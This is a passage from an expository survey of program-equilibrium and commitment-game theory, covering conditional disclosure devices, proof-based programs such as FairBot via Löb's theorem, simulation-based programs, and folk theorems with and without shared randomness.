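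### What a contract gives away

With private information, Peters and Szentes find that contracts generally achieve less than a central mechanism designer could. A mechanism designer is an outsider who asks the players for their types and then instructs each of them what to do. In one of their examples, the row player has one of two equally likely types, and the column player doesn't know which:

| | Left | Right |
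|---|---|---|
| **Type 1, Up** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| **Type 1, Down** | 0, 4 | 2, −1 |
| **Type 2, Up** | 2, −1 | 0, 4 |
| **Type 2, Down** | −1, 4 | 3, 3 |

The players would like to play (Up, Left) when the row player is type 1 and (Down, Right) when the row player is type 2, which gives each of them 3. A designer can arrange this by asking the row player for their type. Lying would reduce the row player's payoff from 3 to 2. If either player refuses to take part, both toss coins to choose their actions, which is the equilibrium of the original game. The row player then gets 1 and the column player 2.5, so both prefer to take part.

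Contracts can't achieve the same result. The column player has to choose Left for one of the row player's types and Right for the other, so the row player has to submit a different contract for each type. But the column player can then submit a contract that permits both actions, read the row player's type from the row player's contract, and choose freely.

Suppose the row player is type 1 and punishes this by playing Up with probability π. The column player gets 3π + 4(1 − π) = 4 − π from Left and 4π − (1 − π) = 5π − 1 from Right. The punishment is harshest when these payoffs are equal, at π = 5/6, but the column player still gets 19/6, or about 3.17. By symmetry, the same is true if the row player is type 2. Since 19/6 is more than 3, the column player would deviate.

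The punishment fails only because the column player knows the row player's type. If the type stayed hidden, the row player could play Down as type 1 and Up as type 2. Whichever action the column player chose, they would then get 4 half the time and −1 half the time, for an average of 1.5.

Knowing the punishers' types doesn't always help a deviator. Peters and Szentes prove that contracts can do everything a designer can if the players' types are independent and each player's payoff depends only on their own type and the actions. Standard auction models meet both conditions. The punishers can then use the same random mixture of actions whatever their types, so their contracts reveal nothing a deviator could use. In the example above, the column player's payoffs depend on the row player's type, so the result doesn't apply.

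### Forges's theorem

The players can reach the agreement in this example under a different model of commitment. In *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013), Françoise Forges considers players who choose conditional commitments after learning their types. She proves that their equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are feasible (including through correlated play), incentive compatible and interim individually rational. She also shows that a single set of commitment devices can produce all of these payoffs.

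Incentive compatibility is necessary because devices can't check types. The owner of a poor machine can submit the same device that the owner of a good one would submit, and the buyer's device will respond to both owners the same way. An agreement that made this profitable would not be an equilibrium.

A small change to Kalai and colleagues' construction shows why the conditions are also sufficient for two players. Each player submits a claimed type along with the target, lottery number and fall-back action. If the targets match, the devices carry out the agreement for the claimed types. Otherwise, the fall-back action punishes the player who submitted a different target, and this action may depend on the punisher's true type. Players gain nothing by claiming a false type, because the agreement is incentive compatible, or by submitting a different target, because it is interim individually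 rational. A device can respond to the other player's claimed type only if the targets match, so a deviator learns nothing.

In Peters and Szentes's example, these devices would hold a deviating column player to 1.5, so both players can get 3. The two theorems differ because they allow different commitments. Celik and Peters explain in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* that Forges avoids infinite regress by restricting the contracts players may use. Peters and Szentes allow every contract players can write in their language, including those that exploit whatever another contract reveals. Programs that can read one another's entire code are closer to Peters and Szentes's model, unless part of the code stays private.

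Both models also bind players before they know everyone's type. In *Cheap talk and commitment in Bayesian games*, a 2016 seminar, Forges considered players who can still reject a contract after they talk. A buyer who learns from the talk that the machine is poor would reject the price of 8.5. *Feasibility and individual rationality in two-person Bayesian games* (2015) studies this stricter requirement when only one player has private information, and finds that in some games no agreement satisfies it.

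Private information also makes the one-shot folk theorem differ from the repeated one. *Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* compares the two in games, such as contributing to a public good, where types are independent, each player's payoff depends only on their own type, and a single punishment works against every type of a player. In these games, every equilibrium payoff of the infinitely repeated game can also be achieved through commitment in the one-shot game, but the reverse isn't true.

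### Disclosure that depends on the other device

DiGiovanni and Clifton, of the Center on Long-Term Risk in London, remove the incentive compatibility requirement by letting devices prove their owners' types. Each device has two parts. The first discloses its owner's type to some, all or none of the other players, and the second chooses an action. Both the disclosures and the action can depend on which devices the others have submitted, and the action can also depend on the types the others disclose and on a common random signal.

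Their theorem states that the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are feasible and interim individually rational. These include every ex post efficient payoff that is interim individually rational. Interim individual rationality excludes some efficient payoffs, although the paper sometimes describes the result as making all of them attainable. For example, giving the machine away is efficient, but the seller would rather keep it.

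For a given agreement, the players submit devices that follow two rules:

- Disclose the owner's type to each player who has submitted the agreed device, and to nobody else.
- If everyone has submitted the agreed device, play the owner's part in the agreement for the disclosed types. If one player hasn't, play the owner's part in punishing that player.

If all players submit the agreed devices, they learn one another's types and can carry out the agreement. Suppose there are three players and player 1 submits a different device. Players 2 and 3 still disclose their types to each other, so they can coordinate a punishment that depends on both types. Player 1 learns neither type and therefore faces the punishment in the definition of interim individual rationality. Player 1 earns no more by deviating than under the agreement, even if the different device would have disclosed the same information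 and played the same action as the agreed one.

If both players followed the rule "disclose if the other player discloses", the outcome would be undecided, as it would be if each promised to match the other's action. Like Kalai and colleagues, DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by making the rule depend on which device the other player has submitted.

The model assumes that players can withhold their types but can't disclose false ones. In the machine example, the seller's device could give the buyer's device a reliable inspection report, and the price would be 11 for a good machine or 3 for a poor one. This works even if three in four machines are poor, a case in which no incentive-compatible agreement always leads to trade. The buyer then gains 1.5 on average. If the seller could forge the report, the owner of a poor machine would again gain 9 instead of 1, and the agreement would fail.

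### When ordinary disclosure is enough

Players who can prove their types may not need conditional devices. If the owner of a good machine can show the buyer an inspection report, a buyer who sees no report will infer that the machine is poor. Economists call this unraveling. The players with the best news disclose it, which gives those with the next best news a reason to disclose theirs, until anyone who stays silent is known to be the worst type.

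Unraveling can fail if the proof also reveals something harmful. An earlier version of the paper, DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), analyses a territorial dispute between two countries. Country 1 offers a division, and if country 2 rejects it, they fight. Country 2 may be weak or strong, and only it knows which. It also has a weak point in one of two places. Country 1 would gain by attacking the right place but lose more by attacking the wrong one, so it won't attack without knowing where the weak point is. Any inspection that proved country 2's strength would also reveal the weak point.

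Suppose the territory is worth 1, fighting costs each country 0.1, and country 2 wins with probability 0.3 if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong. Fighting is worth 0.2 to a weak country 2 and 0.6 to a strong one. If the two types are equally likely, country 1 can offer 0.6, which both types accept, and keep 0.4. It can also offer 0.2, which only the weak type accepts. Country 1 then keeps 0.8 half the time and gets 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from war the other half, for an average of 0.5. Since 0.5 is more than 0.4, country 1 makes the lower offer, and a strong country 2 goes to war.

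Inspections wouldn't prevent this war, because a strong country 2 would do better to keep the inspectors out. If it let them in, country 1 would offer it 0.6, the same as country 2 expects from fighting, and would then attack the weak point.

With conditional disclosure, country 2 admits inspectors only if country 1 has committed to leaving the weak point alone and offering 0.7 to a strong country 2 and 0.3 to a weak one. This prevents the war. A strong country 2 gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, a weak one gets 0.3 instead of 0.2, and country 1 still averages 0.5. Forges's theorem excludes this agreement because a weak country 2 would claim to be strong.

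The conditional device is needed here only because country 2 can't prove its strength separately. If it could, a strong country 2 would do so without any commitment from country 1, and the two would avoid war.

*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) gives another reason to doubt that informed players always need commitment. It studies voluntary disclosure when the other side would use full information to leave the informed player with as little as possible. The equilibrium payoffs are almost the same as those an outside designer could produce by choosing what information to pass on. However, some equilibria leave the informed player worse off than if they had no evidence to disclose. The model has only one informed player and does not include programs.

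Incentive compatibility can also exclude agreements that create more total value. DiGiovanni and Clifton show this with an auction in which both bidders pay their bids. Two firms each have a private valuation *s*, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its valuation, and each bids *s*²/2 and expects to gain *s*²/2. A firm with a valuation of 0.8 therefore expects to gain 0.32.

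With conditional disclosure, the firms can agree that the one with the higher valuation bids a tiny amount and the other bids nothing. The firm with a valuation of 0.8 has the higher valuation 80% of the time, so it expects to gain almost 0.8 · 0.8 = 0.64. Averaged over all valuations, the firms' total gain rises from 1/3 to almost 2/3. The agreement isn't incentive compatible, because a firm with a low valuation would claim a high one. If both firms bid nothing and a coin decides the winner, neither has to disclose anything, but their total gain averages only 1/2.

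### Keeping types out of the code

Conditional disclosure is harder when programs can read each other's code. If a program's text contains its owner's type, the other player can read that type before the program decides whether to disclose it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest storing private information separately from the strategy code, so that players can show the code without revealing the information.

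They also suggest that AI agents could place copies of themselves in a sealed environment. The copies would read each other's full code and report only the actions and disclosures that the devices permit. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the environment would delete its contents. The players would still have to trust the environment and verify that the code inside it is the code that governs the agents outside. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and ability to commit that their theorem assumes.

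The devices in their theorem also have to match exactly, like Tennenholtz's programs. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore give a second version, in which programs run one another and test whether the others disclose and cooperate. To avoid running one another forever, the programs occasionally cooperate without completing the test, so this version is only an approximate equilibrium. If this happens with probability 1% at each step, a deviator can gain at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

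## Programs that need not be identical, 2013 to 2025

Adding a space to one of two copies of CliqueBot, or rewording it, makes both programs defect. Oesterheld gave an example in an interview with Filan (2026) on episode 49 of the podcast AXRP. One player writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". These programs defect against each other, even though both players had the same rule in mind.

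A program could contain a list of other program texts to cooperate with. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014; another version of LaVictoire and colleagues' paper) objects that somebody would then have to do all the reasoning in advance. The program still couldn't recognise a cooperative opponent that its author hadn't thought of.

Researchers call an equilibrium robust if harmless changes to the code don't break it. They have no formal definition of robustness, and Oesterheld told Filan that a game theorist who came to his conference poster found the omission strange. In practice, the proposals all make a program respond to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written.

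In 2013, Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge studied programs that state conditions on what the other programs do. A general procedure then looks for a combination of actions that fits all the conditions. Barasz and colleagues point out that in many interesting cases several combinations fit, or none does. For example, if two programs each promise to match the other's action, any pair of matching actions fits.

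### Programs that look for proofs

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and otherwise defects. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. These axioms can express facts about programs through Gödel numbers.

It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do. Each cooperates if it can prove that the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that they cooperate. His proof uses a theorem by the logician Martin Löb about any statement *P*:

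If Peano arithmetic proves "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", then it proves *P*.

This is surprising because a proof system usually can't establish that what it proves is true. For example, "if a contradiction is provable, then it is true" amounts to the claim that the system is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved this claim would also prove the contradiction, so a consistent system can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

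The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself, much as CliqueBot's code does. Let *L* be the sentence "if *L* is provable, then *P* is true". The system can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose *L* is provable. Then the system can also prove that *L* is provable. Combining this with *L* itself gives a proof of *P*.
2. By assumption, if *P* is provable, then *P* is true. So if *L* is provable, *P* is true.
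3. That conclusion is *L*, so the system has now proved *L*.
4. Since *L* is provable, step 2 gives *P*.

To apply the theorem to two FairBots, let *A* be the statement that program 1 cooperates with program 2, and *B* the statement that program 2 cooperates with program 1. By definition, program 2 cooperates if *A* is provable, and program 1 cooperates if *B* is provable. So if "*A* and *B*" is provable, it is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication from the two definitions, so by Löb's theorem it also proves "*A* and *B*". Each program therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

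The argument also works when the two programs have different texts. They can differ by an extra space, be written in different programming languages or encode programs as numbers in different ways. They can even use different proof systems if these have enough in common.

When both players submit FairBot, neither gains by switching to another program. FairBot cooperates only if it proves that its opponent cooperates, so a deviator can never get 5 (assuming that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements). A deviator gets 3 by provably cooperating and at most 1 otherwise.

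The outcome depends, however, on what the program tries to prove. If it searched for a proof that its opponent defects, defected if it found one and cooperated otherwise, the same argument would show that two copies defect. The argument does not depend on which action is labelled "cooperate" and which "defect", so the programmer has to choose which outcome the proof will bring about.

### Limits on the length of proofs

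FairBot as defined so far isn't really a program. No general procedure can decide whether a statement has a proof, and a search for a proof that doesn't exist may never end.

In 2019 Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. His program checks every possible proof up to a fixed length, say a million characters. It cooperates if one of them shows that the opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. This search always ends. Two of these programs cooperate if their limits are high enough, and the limits don't have to be equal.

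Even so, checking every text of up to a million characters would take far longer than any computer could run. It may also be difficult or impossible to prove anything about an opponent's output if the opponent is a large neural network, as Cooper and colleagues point out. Oesterheld and Filan both treat the proofs as a model of players who have good reasons for their beliefs about each other, and Filan adds that Löb's theorem may or may not hold in that looser setting.

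In 2022, Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell introduced a variant that needs less logic. It cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Against an exact copy, both halves of this statement mean the same thing, so the proof is trivial.

### How far proofs reach in other games

The argument for two FairBots extends to other two-player games. Suppose the players agree on a strategy for each of them. Each submits a program that plays its agreed strategy if it can prove that the other program will play its own, and otherwise plays the minimax strategy against the other player. By Löb's theorem, both programs play their agreed strategies. A player who submits a different program gets the agreed payoff if that program provably plays the agreed strategy, and otherwise gets at most the minimax payoff. If programs output mixed strategies, as in Tennenholtz's model,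 this construction achieves every payoff profile in his theorem for two players.

With three players, the programs also have to identify which player to punish. If player 1 submits a program that breaks the agreement, player 2's program can't prove that player 1 will comply. It can't prove that player 3 will comply either, because player 3's program will be punishing player 1. The failed proofs therefore don't show player 2's program which of the two broke the agreement. Copy-matching programs descended from CliqueBot don't have this problem, because they can check directly whose text has changed.

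### A program that sometimes doesn't look

Running the opponent's program is simpler than proving things about it, but two programs that simulate each other to copy the result would run forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that has a small probability ε of cooperating without running a simulation. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program, with its own code as the input, and copies the action.

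When two of these programs meet, the first usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. Each program in the chain has probability ε of cooperating without running a simulation, so the chain ends with probability 1, and the earlier programs all copy the last one's cooperation. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 2 for ε = 1/3 and 99 for ε = 0.01.

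Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous action. For the program, the "previous round" takes place inside a simulation.

To see when two copies are in equilibrium, suppose player 2 submits Oesterheld's program and player 1 submits one that defects with probability *q*. Player 2's program defects with probability *r* = (1 − ε)*q*, since it has to look and then see a defection. The simulation uses fresh random numbers, so the two players' final actions are independent. With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, player 1 gets

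3(1 − *q*)(1 − *r*) + 5*q*(1 − *r*) + *qr* = 3 + 2*q* − 3*r* − *qr*.

Substituting for *r* gives

3 − (1 − 3ε)*q* − (1 − ε)*q*².

If ε is at most 1/3, this is never more than 3, so deviating brings no gain. If ε is larger, the middle term is positive, and for small *q* it outweighs the last term. With ε = 0.4, for example, always defecting earns 2.6, but defecting one time in six earns about 3.02.

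Rare defections are the hardest to deter because the punishment usually falls on a player who is cooperating at the time. A player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and loses 3 by cooperating with a defector. The threat therefore works only if 3(1 − ε) is at least 2, which means ε can be at most 1/3. This bound depends on the payoffs. In the game in Oesterheld's 2022 note, a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, so ε can be as high as 2/3.

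The program is slightly exploitable. A player who always defects against it gets 1 + 4ε, and its owner gets 1 − ε. The owner's loss corresponds to tit for tat's loss in the first round against a player who never cooperates.

Oesterheld also turns other strategies for two-player repeated games into programs, which inherit properties of the original strategies. Each strategy must depend only on the opponent's last action. If it also depended on its own last action, the program would have to simulate both players, and each simulation would usually start two more.

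### Where one simulation is too few

This method falls well short of Tennenholtz's theorem, even with two players. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which player 1 has $3 to keep or send. Money sent to player 2 doubles, and player 2 can return $4 or keep everything:

| | Player 2 is fair | Player 2 is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 keeps** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Player 1 sends** | 4, 2 | 0, 6 |

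The players would like to send and be fair, which gives them payoffs of 4 and 2. These exceed the minimax payoffs of 3 and 0, so copy-matching programs can achieve them.

Now suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's program once, and player 2's program is greedy with probability *q*. The simulation reveals greed with probability *q* at most, so player 1 sends the money with probability at least 1 − *q*. Player 2 then gets at least

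(1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*) = 2 + 2*q* − 4*q*².

For *q* = 1/4, this is 2.25, so player 2 prefers to be greedy a quarter of the time.

Simulating twice solves the problem. If player 1 sends only when two independent simulations both come out fair, player 2 gets (1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*) = 2 − 6*q*² + 4*q*³, which is never more than 2. Player 2 can then submit a program that is always fair and simulates nothing, so the process ends. But this works only because player 2 doesn't need to check on player 1. If both programs ran two independent simulations, the tree of simulations would again keep growing.

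### Which designs cooperate with each other

Players who choose their designs independently might choose different ones. Oesterheld's 2022 note examines whether the robust designs still cooperate with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It covers FairBot and PrudentBot, both by Barasz and colleagues, as well as Oesterheld's own simulation-based program and the FairBot variant by Critch, Dennis and Russell.

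PrudentBot corrects what its designers see as FairBot's main fault, which is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and gets 3 when it could have had 5. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 5.

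Checking that condition takes a proof system stronger than Peano arithmetic. To show that FairBot defects against an unconditional defector, PrudentBot has to show that FairBot won't find a proof that the defector cooperates. Peano arithmetic can't rule out such a proof, because an inconsistent system proves everything and Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore adds the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

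Oesterheld explained to Filan that exploiting unconditional cooperators has its own risk. A player might choose at random between a program that always cooperates, one that cooperates only with opponents who would cooperate with the first program, one that cooperates only with opponents who would cooperate with the second, and so on. An opponent who exploits the unconditional cooperator would lose the cooperation of the next program in the series.

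Oesterheld finds that the four designs are compatible. For instance, FairBot cooperates with his simulation-based program. That program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so it cooperates whenever FairBot does. If there is a proof that the program cooperates, FairBot cooperates, and so the program does too. Such a proof exists, again by Löb's theorem.

PrudentBot needs one adjustment because Oesterheld's program cooperates with a defector with probability ε. PrudentBot must require a proof that the other program defects against a defector with probability at least θ, for some θ below 1, rather than with certainty. If θ is 0.9, it cooperates with a simulation-based program whose ε is 0.1 but defects against one whose ε is 0.2. CliqueBot is compatible with none of the four.

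The note also remarks that none of the robust approaches was sufficient to prove Tennenholtz's theorem for games with any number of players.

### Why three players are harder

If Oesterheld's program simulated two opponents instead of one, each simulation would start two more with probability 1 − ε. The expected number would be 2(1 − ε) at the first level, 4(1 − ε)² at the second, and so on. For ε below 1/2, there is a real chance that the process never ends. Cooper and colleagues show that the probability *f* that it does end satisfies

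*f* = ε + (1 − ε)*f*²,

and that it is at most ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.01, the programs would produce an action only about 1% of the time.

In some games, a program can simulate one randomly chosen opponent instead. Suppose each of three players either gives 1 to everyone, themselves included, or keeps 2. If each player's program simulates a random opponent and copies its move, cooperation is an equilibrium for ε up to 1/3. It doesn't matter who defected first, because a defection punishes every other player.

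In another game, it does matter. Players 2 and 3 can each give 3 to everyone, including themselves, or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can do nothing, or can move 3 from player 2 to player 3 or vice versa. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6. A player who defects gains 5. If the other player stops giving in response, the defector loses 3, so player 1 has to take away another 3 to make the defection unprofitable. But if player 1's program simulates player 2 and the result is a defection, that result doesn't show whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

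### A repeated game inside the programs

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by making all the simulations stop together. They first assume that all programs can read the same random sequence of numbers between 0 and 1. Each program finds the first number below ε and uses its position in the sequence as the round number in an imagined repeated game. For example, if the second number is the first one below ε, it is round 2.

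In round 1, a program acts without simulating anything. In later rounds, it finds out what happened earlier by running every program, including itself, on shortened copies of the sequence. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.42, 0.73, 0.05:

| What the program reads | Which round it is in |
|---|---|
| 0.42, 0.73, 0.05, … | 3 |
| 0.73, 0.05, … | 2 |
| 0.05, … | 1 |

The real programs all read the whole sequence, so they are in round 3. They run all the programs on the sequence that starts with 0.05 to get the actions of round 1, and on the one that starts with 0.73 to get those of round 2. Each program then applies its strategy for the repeated game to this history and plays the resulting action in the base game.

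The process always ends, because every simulation is in an earlier round than the program that started it, and programs in round 1 simulate nothing. It also ends if the players use different values of ε, or if one of them submits another kind of program that meets some mild conditions. A program cannot detect that it is being simulated, because a shortened random sequence looks like any other.

Without stored results, a program in round 11 of a three-player game would start more than a million simulations, counting those inside other simulations. For small ε, the expected number is infinite even though the process always ends. But most of these simulations repeat one another. The ten earlier rounds have only 3 · 10 = 30 different results, so a program that stores and reuses each result avoids nearly all of the work. The expected running time is then finite and grows as a polynomial in 1/ε,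 provided the strategies themselves are quick to compute.

### The full theorem with shared randomness

The players receive a payoff only from the last round of the imagined game. The probability that round *t* is the last is ε(1 − ε)^(*t* − 1). With δ = 1 − ε, this equals (1 − δ)δ^(*t* − 1), the weight of round *t* in the average payoff of a discounted repeated game. Cooper and colleagues prove that the players' expected payoffs in the program game equal these discounted averages, even if one player submits a different program, as long as the programs halt.

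The folk theorem for repeated games therefore carries over. For any payoff profile that is feasible with correlated play and gives each player strictly more than their minimax payoff, these programs have an equilibrium with those payoffs if ε is small enough. The shared sequence also provides the common random draw for agreements that need one.

Just as players in a repeated game have to be patient enough, ε has to be small enough. Programs that imitate a trigger strategy can sustain mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma if ε is at most 1/2, and the (4, 1.5) agreement with a coin toss in every round if ε is at most 0.2. An agreement that gives player 2 only 1.02 requires ε to be at most about 0.01, so the programs have to simulate about a hundred rounds on average. Unlike copy-matching programs, these programs can't sustain an agreement that gives player 2 exactly 1.

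Players may also have private random numbers, which a deviator could use to avoid detection. A program that defected on a private coin toss might cooperate in the others' simulations and defect in the real game. No general procedure can determine whether a program's output depends on its private numbers. Cooper and colleagues' programs instead check whether a simulated program reads those numbers at all, and can punish it if it does. Punishers may still need private randomness, for example to toss a coin in matching pennies, and the theorem allows for this.

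If nobody supplies a shared random sequence, the players might make one. Each could write a random sequence into their program, and the programs could combine the sequences by a jointly controlled lottery. Since a program can't contain an infinite sequence, Cooper and colleagues suggest short random seeds from which the programs would compute a longer sequence. There would then be a last possible round, and a program that detected it could safely defect. Cooper and colleagues expect the gain from defecting to shrink as the seeds get longer, but they leave the details to later work.

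DiGiovanni and Clifton's simulation-based programs also stop together, but they rely on a shared device to do so, and they can read one another's mixed strategies directly. Vojtěch Kovařík, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2024) give the players a joint simulation device. It simulates the whole interaction between them and, with probability 1 − ε, lets the simulated players use such a device themselves. This also produces the full folk theorem, and Cooper and colleagues describe their own programs as roughly a way to achieve the same thing without a central device.

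### Three pirates without a shared sequence

Without a shared sequence, each program can use a private one and pass shortened copies of it to the programs it simulates. The simulations still end, but the players may be in different rounds, and one player's simulation may show a defection that another's doesn't.

Cooper and colleagues use a game between three pirates with 30 gold pieces to show what this costs. Each pirate can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer:

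- If all cooperate, each gets 10.
- If any defect, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets 0, unless two pirates have hired lawyers.
- If two pirates hire lawyers, every pirate gets 9, whatever the third does.
- A single lawyer has no effect if somebody defects. If nobody defects, the pirate who hired the lawyer gets 9 and the others get 10.

The pirates would like to cooperate. If one defects, the other two can hold that pirate to 9, but only if they both hire lawyers.

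With a shared sequence, both see the defection in the same rounds. A pirate who defected from round 1 onwards would get 14 if the game ended there and 9 otherwise, for an average of 9 + 5ε. This is no more than 10 if ε is at most 1/5.

With private sequences, pirate 1 can submit a program that checks the number immediately after the first one below ε, defects if this number is below 3/4, and cooperates otherwise. Shortening a sequence never removes this number, so all of pirate 2's simulations of pirate 1 agree, and simulating more rounds doesn't help. There is a 3/4 chance that they all show defection and a 1/4 chance that they all show cooperation. The same is true for pirate 3, independently of pirate 2's result and of pirate 1's actual move.

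Suppose pirates 2 and 3 hire lawyers when they see a defection. They both do so with probability 9/16. If pirate 1 really defects, the average payoff is

(9/16) · 9 + (7/16) · 14 ≈ 11.19.

If pirate 1 cooperates, it is

(9/16) · 9 + (7/16) · 10 ≈ 9.44.

Since pirate 1 defects three quarters of the time, the overall average is 10.75, which is more than 10.

Pirates 2 and 3 could respond by defecting instead. Pirate 1 comes first in numerical order and still gets 14 whenever the program defects. When it cooperates, it gets 10 only if neither of the others has seen a defection, which has a probability of 1/16. The average is

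¾ · 14 + ¼ · (10/16) ≈ 10.66.

Cooper and colleagues show that no mixture of punishments does better, so pirate 1 gains by deviating and cooperation isn't an equilibrium.

The probability of 3/4 is well chosen. If pirate 1 always defected, both other pirates would always see it and hire lawyers, and pirate 1 would get 9. If pirate 1 defected only one time in ten, the others could deter pirate 1 by defecting, since their defections would usually come when pirate 1 was cooperating.

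### No simulation-based program can do it

Cooper and colleagues show that no program can save the pirates' agreement if it learns about the others only by running them. Such a program may run the others against any program of the same kind, including one that nobody submitted, but not against a program that compares texts, since the result could then reveal how an opponent's code was written. Cooper and colleagues also exclude programs that punish by running forever.

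The proof assigns each program a round based on how many levels of simulation its random numbers make it run. A program can see only what the others do in earlier rounds. Let *t* be the latest round that pirate 1 reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose pirate 1 defects from round *t* onwards.

Responding with defection can't deter this, because pirate 1 gets at least ¾ · 14 = 10.5. The other two therefore have to hire lawyers. Even if pirate 3 always sees the defection, pirate 2 also has to see it with some probability *s*. Pirate 1's gain from defecting with probability *p* is

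4*p*(1 − *s*) − *s*,

so *s* must be at least 4*p*/(4*p* + 1). Since *p* is at least 3/4, so is *s*. Pirate 2 must therefore reach round *t* + 1 with probability at least 3/4.

But pirate 2 could start defecting in round *t* + 1, so by the same reasoning pirate 1 must reach round *t* + 2 with probability at least 3/4. This contradicts the choice of *t* as the latest such round.

Tennenholtz's programs work in this game without random numbers. Pirates 2 and 3 both read pirate 1's text, so either both find a mismatch or neither does. Comparing texts gives the punishers shared information that separate simulations don't.

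### When separate punishments are enough

The full theorem holds without shared randomness in games with additively separable payoffs, where each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action. Each punisher lowers the target's payoff by the same amount whatever the other punishers do, so it doesn't matter whether they punish at the same time. Cooper and colleagues prove that the programs can reach every payoff profile that is feasible with independent play and gives each player strictly more than the minimax payoff.

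The game in which player 1 moves money between players 2 and 3 has this form. Suppose player 1 punishes whichever of them defects first, and players 2 and 3 defect after any defection. If player 2 defects with probability *q*, each of the other players sees it with probability at least (1 − ε)*q*. Player 2 gains 5*q* and loses at least 6(1 − ε)*q*, so the agreement holds if ε is at most 1/6.

For other games, Cooper and colleagues give conditions that almost exactly describe what their own programs can achieve with private sequences. The conditions compare each agreement with deviations of every probability *q*, assuming that each other player independently detects the deviation with probability *q*.

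Even with two players, Cooper and colleagues' programs still do more than Oesterheld's original. Suppose a greedy player 2 in the trust game leaves player 1 with 2 and keeps 4, while a charitable one does the reverse. If player 2 is greedy about half the time, player 1 does about as well by sending the money as by keeping it. Oesterheld's program can't sustain an agreement to be greedy only half the time, because it sees a single action, and a player who is always greedy could have taken the same greedy action as one who is greedy half the time. Their programs can follow a fixed schedule of greedy and charitable rounds, so any departure is visible.

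Nobody has yet determined which equilibria simulation-based programs in general can reach without shared randomness. The program that simulates a fair player twice already goes beyond Cooper and colleagues' main design. They sketch a more general design that takes several independent samples of what the others do in early rounds and lets players have different probabilities of reaching each round, but they only conjecture what it can achieve.

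Different probabilities are sometimes necessary. In another example from Cooper and colleagues, a government chooses between democracy and dictatorship while 99 citizens choose whether to pay taxes, and only a tax strike by all 99 can bring the government down. Deterring tax evasion requires the government to be more likely than any citizen to reach very late rounds, while deterring dictatorship requires some citizen to be more likely than the government to reach certain earlier rounds. These conditions cannot both hold if every player stops with a fixed probability in each round. Other distributions satisfy the conditions that Cooper and colleagues prove are necessary, but it is unknown whether any programs reach the agreement.

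## What so many equilibria mean for cooperation

A folk theorem is considered stronger when it covers more payoffs. But having more equilibria also makes it harder for a player to decide which program to submit, because the other player might have any of them in mind.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, two thirds of the feasible payoffs, measured by area, are equilibrium payoffs of the program game. The feasible payoffs form a kite with diagonals of length 2√2 and 5√2, so its area, half the product of the diagonals, is 10. The theorem requires only that each player get at least 1, which shortens the longer diagonal to (10/3)√2 and reduces the area to 20/3.

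The equilibrium payoffs run from mutual defection, at (1, 1), to bargains like (13/3, 1), where one player takes the whole gain from cooperating. Only a quarter of the region's area gives both players at least 2, halfway between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. The efficient payoffs lie on two edges of the region, so they have no area. These shares aren't probabilities, since players don't pick a point at random. But the theorem shows only that cooperation can be an equilibrium, and nearly every worse outcome can be one too.

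Which equilibrium the players will reach is the problem of equilibrium selection. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, see it as a limit on all the folk theorems for commitment, including those of Tennenholtz and of Kalai and colleagues. Players can reach any efficient payoff profile that these theorems cover, but to agree on one, they may first have to agree on what would happen without an agreement.

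### Two reasonable programs that punish each other

Kalai and colleagues describe two players who both want an item that they can't divide, such as custody of a child. One of them gets it only if that player insists and the other yields:

| | Column insists | Column yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Row insists** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Row yields** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

Both players would much rather agree on an outcome than fail to agree, and they disagree only about who should get 3 and who should get 2. Suppose each submits a copy-matching program for the outcome they prefer. The two programs' texts differ, so each program punishes the other player.

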